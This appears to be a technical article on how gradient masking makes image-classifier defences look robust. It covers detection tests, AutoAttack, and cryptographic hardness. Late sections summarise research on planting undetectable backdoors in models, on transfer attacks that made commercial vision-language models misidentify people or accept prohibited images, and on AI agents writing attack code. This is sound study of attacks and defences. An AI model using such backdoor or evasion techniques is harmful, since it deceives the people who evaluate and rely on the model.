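*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes adding a fixed bias to the scores that keeps pushing the search in a wrong direction, whereas AAA disturbs only the local slope. It tests this defence against EOT and against PendulumAttack, which estimates a defence's pattern and exploits it. The paper reports stronger robustness than AAA or random logit scaling under whichever attack did better. But EOT only averages out randomness, and a fixed bias has none, so only the PendulumAttack results support the claim that such a bias withstands adaptive attackers.

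## Tests that reveal gradient masking

The surest way to show that a model masks its gradients is to break it with a better attack, but nobody knows in advance which attack will work. Researchers have therefore looked for easier tests, most of which check for results that a working attack could not produce.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five such results in 2018. Gomes's measurements on CIFAR-10 networks illustrate four of them. The table gives accuracy under each attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 unless the heading gives another.

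| Training | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with extra unlabelled images | 66.5% | 59.0% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 65% | 57.0% |
| FGSM, after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with clipped weight updates | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41% | 0.0% |
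| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67% | 39.0% |

The last two rows are published variants of adversarial training. The accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, or of 1% for SPSA, so Gomes probably used about 200 images, and about 100 for SPSA. With so few images, a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

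**A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** PGD can correct its direction as it goes, so it should do at least as well as FGSM. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck, as it did on the one-pixel ripple. No network in the table shows this sign. The network with catastrophic overfitting shows the reverse, because FGSM fails on it. Gomes therefore proposed treating a large gap between one-step and stronger attacks as another warning sign. But the ordinary network also has a large gap, of 43 points, even though it does not mask gradients from PGD.

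**If a black-box attack beats a white-box one**, using queries or a surrogate model, the target model's own gradients are misleading. An attacker with full knowledge could always run the black-box attack, so the white-box result should be at least as good. This test can miss masking when the black-box attack is weak. On the network with clipped updates, SPSA left 41% accuracy and PGD left 11.5%, although the true accuracy under attack was zero. On Adversarial Interpolation, the accuracies under the two attacks were within half a point of each other, and both were 34 points too high.

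**An attack with no limit on perturbation size falls short of 100% success.** Without a limit, a strong enough attack can always reduce accuracy to zero, as with the ballot classifiers at 255/255, so the 4% accuracy that remained on Adversarial Interpolation proves that PGD failed there. PGD can pass this test and still overestimate accuracy at a smaller limit, as it did on Feature Scatter by 28.5 points at 8/255.

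One test for gradient masking is to try 100,000 or more random points in the box of allowed perturbations around each image that survived the attack. If any point is misclassified, the attack missed an adversarial example, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. But random sampling rarely finds one, even on fragile models. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values with equally large weights, and the label flips when the score rises by 5% of the largest increase possible within the box. A uniformly random point flips the label with a probability of about 0.0000008, so 100,000 points find an adversarial example only 8% of the time, while FGSM finds one in one step.

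**A larger budget doesn't help the attack.** A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget. If measured accuracy rises, as it did for the ballot classifiers under Auto-PGD, the attack has missed adversarial examples. A slow fall is suspicious but doesn't prove that the attack failed, because robust accuracy doesn't have to drop at any particular rate. Doubling the budget lowered measured accuracy by 26 points for the network trained with extra images and by 3.5 points for Adversarial Interpolation.

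The network with clipped updates passes the four comparisons that the table allows. PGD is more effective against it than FGSM or SPSA, succeeds more often when larger perturbations are allowed, and reduces accuracy to zero when their size is unlimited. With limited perturbations, however, PGD still misses adversarial examples for 11.5% of the images. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of tests might not cover every case.

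### A masked defence that passes the list

Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of the listed signs as proof that a defense does not mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that did so and present parametric noise injection as a counterexample. The designers of this existing defense had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

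The defence replaces a weight or an internal value $v_i$ by

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with the same spread as the layer's own values, and training learns the strength $\alpha_i$. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet labels, with adversarial training in every case, and attacked it with ten PGD steps and five restarts. EOT averaged 25 gradients at each step. The budget in the table is 4/255.

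| Noise | Unaltered images | PGD | PGD with EOT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.12% | 50.94% | Not needed |
| On weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| On weights, one strength per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| On weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| On layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| On layer outputs, one strength per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

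Every version of the noise seems to help under plain PGD, but all of them are worse than no noise under EOT. The remaining accuracy of 43% to 48% comes from the adversarial training, so masking inflated the networks' accuracy but accounted for only part of it.

EOT used 25 times as many gradients as the attack on the network without noise, which could bias the comparison. The effect is probably small, because You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, report that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network lost only 1.2 points when the attack went from 10 steps to 50 steps with ten restarts. More seriously, Popovic and colleagues didn't check their own networks for the five signs and relied on the original paper's clean result.

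The counterexample is still plausible, because the five signs compare attacks with one another. If a noisy gradient is right slightly more often than wrong, PGD is somewhat effective, so it beats FGSM and improves as the budget grows, just as it would on a model without gradient masking. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the list, but say that it may still miss some cases.

### Plotting the surface

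An evaluator can also plot the loss surface instead of comparing accuracies. They pick two directions $u$ and $v$ and compute the loss $L(au + bv)$ on a grid of values for $a$ and $b$. Cliffs, plateaus or dense bumps in the plot suggest masking.

The choice of directions matters a great deal. Plots by You and Lee use the gradient at the image and a random direction, on a 50 × 50 grid from 0 to 8/255. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues point one axis from the attack's starting image to its final one, which shows the region the attack moved through. Two random directions are the least informative choice, because they are typically nearly perpendicular to the direction that leads to an adversarial example.

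For a randomised model, drawing new random values at each grid point makes even a smooth loss surface look noisy, so the evaluator has to use the same draw at every point or average over many draws at each one.

A flat loss surface doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. A classifier with saturated outputs has the flattest surface of all, yet it may have no robustness. Researchers You and Lee read a flatter surface as a sign of robustness, and this held in the case they plotted, where their training loss flattened the surface and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 37.22% to 41.53%. Because a plot covers only one image, they also averaged the largest curvature over 1,000 test images.

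### A plane that varies by 0.00005

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used a plot to argue that their defence doesn't mask gradients. The defence places four small filters in front of a frozen ImageNet classifier and picks one at random at each call. Training pushes the filters' gradients apart, so that an attack on one filter should fail on the others.

They plotted the loss along two random perpendicular directions of length 1, on a 41 × 41 grid reaching 3/255 each way. They averaged the loss at each point over the same 128 draws. The surface was almost a plane, and the loss varied by only 0.00004 to 0.00005 across it. They took this as evidence that the gradients were informative.

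The scale of the plot undermines that reading. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 1 changes a typical value by about 1/388. At the edge of the plot, a typical value has moved by less than a hundredth of an 8-bit step. The attacks could change every value by up to 4/255, which allows a perturbation of length 6.1, whereas the corner of the plot is at a distance of 0.017.

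Almost any surface without jumps looks like a plane at such close range. Guesmi and Shafique measured a median gradient length of 1.67 on a defended vision transformer. The slope along a random direction of length 1 is then around 0.004, and a plane with that gradient would vary by roughly 0.0001 across the plot. Any model with gradients of that size would therefore show about the same tiny variation in such a small window along random directions. A loss with the earlier ripple in every pixel value would look just as flat, even though PGD fails on it. The plot is evidence against densely packed jumps like those of k-WTA, which were visible over a change of only 0.1%.

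Their second check has a similar problem. They compared the slope computed from the gradient with the slope measured from loss values, again in random directions, and found a median difference of 0.005 to 0.008. They called this small, but it is larger than the typical slope of 0.004 that they were trying to confirm.

An appendix to the same paper contains much better evidence. On the vision transformer at 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 57.62% with 5 EOT draws per step, 44.39% with 10 and 38.57% with 20. The paper's main figure for this attack, 56.74%, is close to the five-draw result, so it overstates robustness by at least 18 points, and accuracy was still falling at 20 draws. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, the attacker can compute the exact average gradient from one gradient through each of the four filters, without sampling.

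A more useful plot would extend to the edge of the budget, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example found by another attack. It would show whether the gradient at the image points towards or away from that example. A plot can reveal a rough surface, but it can't establish that the rest of the box is smooth, because a grid of 1,681 points covers only one plane through a box with thousands of dimensions.

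### Planting adversarial examples

When an attack fails, either the image has no adversarial example or the attack missed it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) alter the model so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then run the original attack on the altered model. If the attack fails there, it has missed an example that exists. They compare this to a unit test, in which programmers check code on a case whose answer they know.

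For each image, the test has four steps:

1. Draw random points well inside the box, and other random points on its boundary.
2. Run all of them through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, one for the inner points and one for the boundary points, until it separates them perfectly. Skip the image if it can't.
4. Attack the resulting two-label classifier, starting from the original image.

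Every boundary point is now an adversarial example within the budget. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. They also rescale the new logits to match the old ones, so any saturation in the original model carries over to the new one.

A high score means little if the planted examples are easy to find. The evaluator therefore also tries about as many random points as the attack made queries, and the attack has to do much better than this baseline. Adding inner points or moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate on any version, it fails the test.

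The test flagged eleven of thirteen published defences whose evaluations were all known or later shown to be too weak. Sarkar and colleagues had claimed 60.15% accuracy for one of the defences, and nobody had yet broken it. The attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04 on the test because a bug let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. Fixing the bug and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

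Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack could pass the basic test while ignoring the detector. The test for these defences therefore has two versions, one where the planted examples escape detection and one where the attacker must find examples that the detector catches. An attack on Yang and colleagues' detector scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

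Two weak evaluations passed the test. In one, the evaluators aimed a working attack away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the two labels are always the same in the altered model. In the other, an evaluation of Feature Scatter, random points alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test any harder.

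An evaluation that fails the test is uninformative, but the defence may still be robust. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation, since the real decision boundary may be harder to reach than the planted one. A defence without an ordinary last layer, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, needs its own version of the test.

### Watching the attack run

Pintor and colleagues monitor the attack rather than the model. They define six indicators, each linked to a known failure and its usual fix.

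| Indicator | When it fires | Usual repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or a loss on the logits |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 | Average the gradients |
| Silent success | The attack passes an adversarial example but returns a later, harmless image | Keep the best image |
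| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still give at least 1% of the total improvement | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the surrogate but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image of the search, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. This failure, called silent success, was a new finding. It occurred on 23% of the images in the original evaluation of k-WTA.

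On k-WTA, the indicator for unstable predictions fired for all ten images checked. A longer attack that averaged 2,000 gradients per step and kept the best image cut accuracy from 67% to 9% on 100 test images. The indicator for incomplete optimization still fired for 6% of those images, which suggests that 9% also overestimates the network's robustness. No indicator fired for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

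Each indicator can miss some gradient masking. The indicator for unstable predictions uses loss values, so it misses the smaller ripple from earlier, $0.0001\sin(100{,}000\,\delta)$. Where the loss is 0.03, it changes by at most 4% within the test radius, although the slope is wrong almost half the time.

The unconstrained-failure test can also raise false alarms. It flagged six further published models, each on at least two of ten images, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. One was the network trained with extra unlabelled images, on which APGD without a limit failed for three or four of the ten images, depending on the loss. In Gomes's table, plain PGD without a limit reduced that network's accuracy to zero, so the fault may lie in APGD's first steps, which grow with the perturbation limit and may turn most pixels black or white. An attack that fails without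 a limit for this reason may still succeed with a limit of 8/255.

### Measuring masking with one number

Gomes wanted to measure the degree of gradient masking instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, and tested five measures. The two he preferred were the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations and the cosine between successive PGD perturbations. Both measure how well the gradient at the image predicts where the attack ends up.

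The first measure was 0.72 for PGD training at 8/255 and between 0.65 and 0.77 for nine published defences that seemed sound. It was 0.48 for Feature Scatter, 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation, 0.12 for clipped updates and 0.07 after catastrophic overfitting. The measure is useful because it takes little compute and gave a low value for Feature Scatter, which had passed most of the other tests.

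However, an ordinary ResNet-18 had the lowest score, 0.06, even though PGD defeats it every time. The cosine measures how much the surface bends, and a surface can bend without masking gradients. The cosine also uses PGD as its standard for a good direction, which doesn't help if PGD fails to find one. Gomes judged the measures partly by how well they tracked the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack, which favors a measure built on FGSM.

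He also measured the length of the gradient, treating longer gradients as a sign of masking. By that measure, a distilled network whose gradient has rounded to zero would appear to be the least masked. He warned that every measure depends on the architecture, so a score is meaningful only when compared with that of a robust network of the same design.

### AutoAttack and its built-in check

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, puts several of these comparisons into one standard procedure. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

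- **APGD with cross-entropy.** APGD, or Auto-PGD, adds momentum to PGD. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if too few of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- **APGD with the DLR loss**, which doesn't saturate.
- **FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
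- **Square Attack**, which uses only queries.

Running an attack with two losses guards against failures that affect only one of them. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy left a distilled network with 99% accuracy, while APGD with DLR reduced it to 0%. On a defence with a detector, accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

AutoAttack can help detect gradient masking because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Square Attack normally does worse than the gradient attacks, so if it finds adversarial examples that they missed, the gradients are suspect. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack, flags an evaluation when Square Attack alone reduces the classifier's accuracy further than the gradient attacks do. Pintor and colleagues note that this flag can miss flawed evaluations because searching without gradients is difficult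 and slow. The flag also doesn't appear if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail.

AutoAttack has failed to reveal masking in several cases. Its two APGD attacks left k-WTA with 35% and 28% accuracy, while an attack using averaged gradients lowered it to 9%. A transfer attack did much better than the full AutoAttack set against an adversarially trained classifier with the differentiable front end. Zimmermann and colleagues found that components of AutoAttack had broken two defences, including Adversarial Interpolation, but failed the unit test, so the accuracies measured with them probably overstate the defences' robustness.

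AutoAttack is a poor transfer attack. Guesmi and Shafique computed perturbations on an undefended surrogate ResNet and applied them to the defended version. The defended model kept 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 53.44% under a momentum attack that averages gradients over nearby images. AutoAttack stops once it has fooled the surrogate and returns the original image if it fails, so its perturbations have little margin for fooling a different model.

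### One model, test by test

Suppose a designer puts a denoising front end before a CIFAR-10 classifier and reports 62% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator takes 1,000 test images and proceeds as follows.

| Test | Result | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submit each image ten times | Identical outputs | No randomness, so no need for EOT |
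| Check gradients at the image | None are zero | No sign of saturation |
| FGSM | 71% | PGD does better, as it should |
| PGD, 200 steps, 5 restarts | 58% | The search has levelled off, so more steps won't help |
| The same at 16/255 | 55% | Suspiciously small fall |
| The same without a limit | 6% | PGD is failing on some images |
| 100,000 random points per surviving image | No successes | Uninformative |
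| Square Attack | 49% | PGD missed adversarial examples, so the model masks its gradients |
| Unit test of PGD | 0.55, random baseline 0.03 | PGD is unfit for this model |
| BPDA, identity for the front end | 25% | Most of the reported robustness was false |
| Unit test of BPDA | 0.98, random baseline 0.03 | No known fault in the new attack |
| BPDA at 16/255 and without a limit | 4% and 0% | Normal behaviour |
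| All attacks together, image by image | 23% | Best available estimate |
| Same attacks, front end removed | 24% | The front end adds no measurable robustness |

Square Attack shows whether gradients are masked, and the unit test then shows that the new attack is more reliable than the old one. The last row follows Popovic and colleagues, who compared each defended network with the same network without the defence, because a defended network can keep a respectable accuracy that comes entirely from something other than the defence.

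The evaluator can report that robust accuracy is at most about 23%, with a sampling error of 2.6 points either way for 1,000 images. The table doesn't show that the 230 surviving images are safe, because a later attack could still find adversarial examples for all of them. The unit test covers only planted examples on an altered model, and the other checks cover only known failures.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's label for a given image. The share of images with both a correct label and a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. The lower bound doesn't depend on gradients or an attacker's skill. The count of reachable thresholds in rounded images was one example. Another is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A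 larger majority guarantees that the vote withstands larger perturbations, apart from a small chance of error in estimating the vote.

Certified accuracy is usually lower than measured accuracy under attack. Guesmi and Shafique list a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet with certified accuracy of 56% for perturbations of length 0.5 and 20% for length 3.0. At that image size, a certificate for length 3.0 guarantees safety against changes to every pixel value only if each change is at most about 2/255. Their own defence kept 27.45% accuracy under attack at length 3.0, and they rightly caution against treating the two numbers as equivalent guarantees. The 20% is a lower bound on the smoothed network's true accuracy at that length, while the 27.45% is an upper bound on their defence's. If the evaluator in the example could certify 80 of the 230 surviving images, the model's robust accuracy on the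 test sample would lie between 8% and 23%.

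## Whether making adversarial examples hard to find is a defence

Xiao and colleagues designed k-WTA to mask gradients, which most researchers treat as a flaw. They cited studies suggesting that highly accurate classifiers always have adversarial examples, and asked whether a designer could make those examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

Cryptography gives this idea some support. An attacker with unlimited time can break any encryption method that uses a short key for long messages by trying every key, but people rely on such methods because nobody has that much time. If finding an adversarial example were as hard as finding a key, the example's existence would hardly matter.

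Making adversarial examples hard to find may not be the only way to defend image classifiers. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) point out that the proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable cover idealised data, not photographs, and that people already classify images robustly. They asked whether computational hardness could protect at least one classifier, and proved that it could.

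### A classifier protected by signatures

The proof uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check a signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

Garg and colleagues start with an ordinary classifier $h$ that has adversarial examples. They attach two things to each input $x$: a signature $s$, and the matching public key, stored in an error-correcting code $c$. The new classifier is

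$$h'(x, s, c) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } x \text{ under the key in } c,\\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A rejected input doesn't count as a successful attack, so an attacker who changes $x$ needs a signature for the changed version, and can't produce one without the secret key. The attacker could sign with a new pair of keys, but the code still decodes to the original key unless the attacker changes more of its bits than the budget allows.

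Suppose $h$ mislabels 5% of untouched inputs, but 95% once an attacker has changed ten well-chosen bits, and signatures are 256 bits long. An efficient attacker can't push the error rate of $h'$ noticeably above 5%, but an attacker with unlimited time can raise it to 95% by changing the ten bits and then trying every possible signature, which changes at most 266 bits in total.

A second construction covers classifiers that must always return a label. Each input carries many copies of a signature, and the classifier returns 1 if any copy is valid and 0 otherwise. Computationally efficient attackers almost never succeed, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one valid copy and turn every 0 into a 1, which makes the classifier wrong half the time.

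These results assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The short signatures needed for the proof require these functions to be exponentially hard to reverse. The constructions are also far from ordinary image classification, because the budget counts how many bits change rather than how far each pixel moves, and photographs don't normally come with signatures. The original classifier $h$ is as fragile as before. Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness can protect a natural task such as classifying images.

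### Hardness from an assumption and hardness from failed attacks

Any efficient attack on the classifier $h'$ would also forge signatures. Confidence in the classifier therefore rests on an assumption that cryptographers have tried to break for decades, rather than on how a few attacks performed against one network.

The case for k-WTA had no such link. Its main theorem is about how densely the jumps are packed, and it doesn't rule out measuring a slope across many plateaus, as Tramèr and colleagues did. The claim that adversarial examples were hard to find was based on failed attacks, and a better attack refuted it.

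Garg and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction. Because a proposed adversarial example is easy to check, they rewrote the search as a logical formula whose solutions are the adversarial examples. If unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, and test inputs are easy to generate, then one can generate formulas that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve more than a negligible share of the time.

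Proving, without unproved assumptions, that a classifier is safe from efficient attackers but not from attackers with unlimited computation would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. Any proof of such safety can therefore be expected to rely on an unproved assumption, and a designer who claims it for a masked model should be able to name that assumption.

### What the attacker pays

Athalye and colleagues held that making an attack ten times slower adds no robustness, and they also objected to limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps. Their argument is sound for delays of that size, but it doesn't cover delays too long for any attacker to wait out. Whether making adversarial examples hard to find is a defence therefore depends on the size of the delay, which has been small for masked image classifiers.

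| Search | Amount of work | As a power of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 gradients | $2^{4}$ |
| 400 steps with 100 random draws each | 40,000 gradients | $2^{15}$ |
| Averaged-gradient attack on k-WTA | 2 million gradients | $2^{21}$ |
| Trying every 256-bit signature | $10^{77}$ checks | $2^{256}$ |

The second row is typical of a thorough attack on a randomised classifier. If a graphics processor computes 10,000 gradients a second for images of CIFAR-10's size, this attack takes four seconds per image, and the attack on k-WTA takes a little over three minutes. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the attack on the randomised classifier would take about 11 hours and the attack on k-WTA about 23 days. That is a long time for an evaluator with one processor, but an attacker may need only one image.

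A defender can also increase the attacker's work more easily with signatures than with classifiers. Each bit added to a signature doubles the work of trying every signature and adds very little work for the defender. A defender who doubles the noise in a classifier's gradients makes the attacker average four times as many draws, but usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images. Running a purifier for twice as long roughly doubles the attacker's work per step, but also doubles the defender's work on every image. The amount of work an attack takes matters more when the attacker can only submit queries, because the defender can then limit their number.

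An attack also has to be invented only once and can then be reused many times. Researchers introduced BPDA in 2018, and it still worked against learned compression in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the usual way of breaking image defences, in which a person writes code that then carries out the attack.

A transfer attack may avoid the target's loss surface. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public CLIP models, which match images with text. They then submitted the resulting images to commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing those models' weights or architecture. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept prohibited images, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

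That experiment didn't test masking defences, so it doesn't measure how often transfer attacks defeat them. The signature-based classifier does resist transfer attacks, because an input perturbed using another model has no valid signature.

### A classifier that passes every efficient test

Making adversarial examples hard to find can also hide them from the person testing a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a client. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that it gets a different label. In their example, the maker of a loan classifier sells applicants small changes that guarantee approval.

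One of their constructions adds a signature check to an existing classifier. The check treats part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the label if the signature is valid. Only the contractor can sign, so nobody else can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, even with a full description of the altered one. If the original was perfectly robust, every input to the new classifier has an adversarial example, but no efficient attack finds any. The construction again assumes only that one-way functions exist.

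A client who inspects the network might notice the backdoor's signature check. Further training might not remove it, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that its output stays the same but the gradient of any loss with respect to its weights is zero. The rebuilt network stores its weights redundantly, so changing any single weight has no effect.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosine units:

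$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Ordinary training draws the $g_i$ at random and learns only the $w_i$. The contractor instead draws each $g_i$ so that its product with a secret vector $k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign and flips the label. Distinguishing these $g_i$ from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. But anyone who sees an input before and after the backdoor is used can recover $k$ by subtracting one from the other.

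The theorem implies that no efficient test can accept every robust classifier and reject every classifier with adversarial examples nearby, because a client could use such a test to tell an honest network from a backdoored one. PGD, AutoAttack, plots of the loss and unit tests with planted examples would therefore give essentially the same results on both networks. Similarly, an efficient certification method that never certifies a fragile classifier would also fail to certify the robust one.

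The result assumes a robust training method that nobody yet has for images, and the version that hides the backdoor from someone reading the weights covers only small networks with random features. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other common training methods. The result also isn't evidence that ordinary masked classifiers are this hard to attack. The risk is greatest when the evaluator doesn't trust whoever trained the model.

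The client can still protect the model without detecting the backdoor, by averaging its output over random noise added to the input. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has a slope of at most $0.8/\sigma$, whatever the contractor did, so a perturbation much shorter than $\sigma$ can barely change it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged model also stays accurate if the true answer varies smoothly with the input. The guarantee is weak for larger perturbations. To keep the output within 0.5 for every change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2.8, almost three times the full range of a pixel value.

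### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

If each new defence needs an expert to break it, the expert's time may cost more than the computing. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied.

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their program first tries removing layers of the defended network or replacing the layers' gradients using BPDA. It then searches over known attacks, loss functions and settings, and adds attacks aimed at the images that survived earlier ones. On 10 of 24 defences, it produced 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. The program can only combine methods that people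 have supplied, and Yao and colleagues thought that inventing truly new attacks could not yet be automated.

Language models can write new attack code instead of choosing from a list. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of 51 published defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An attack succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives the number of published defences on which each agent completed each stage.

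| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the defence correctly | 12 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Get a useful FGSM step | 6 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Succeed with PGD | 5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The best agent broke 11 of the 51 published defences, or 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the most teaching exercises, 18 of 24, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

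Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came before it had computed any gradient, because it couldn't get the defence's code to run in the required form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Gradient masking caused some of the later failures. One agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When PGD followed a misleading gradient, the agents never found the right fix.

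Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack on their benchmark doesn't prove that a defence is broken, because they may have run the defence with poor settings. The benchmark scores also predate much more capable models, so they don't show how well current agents would do. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.
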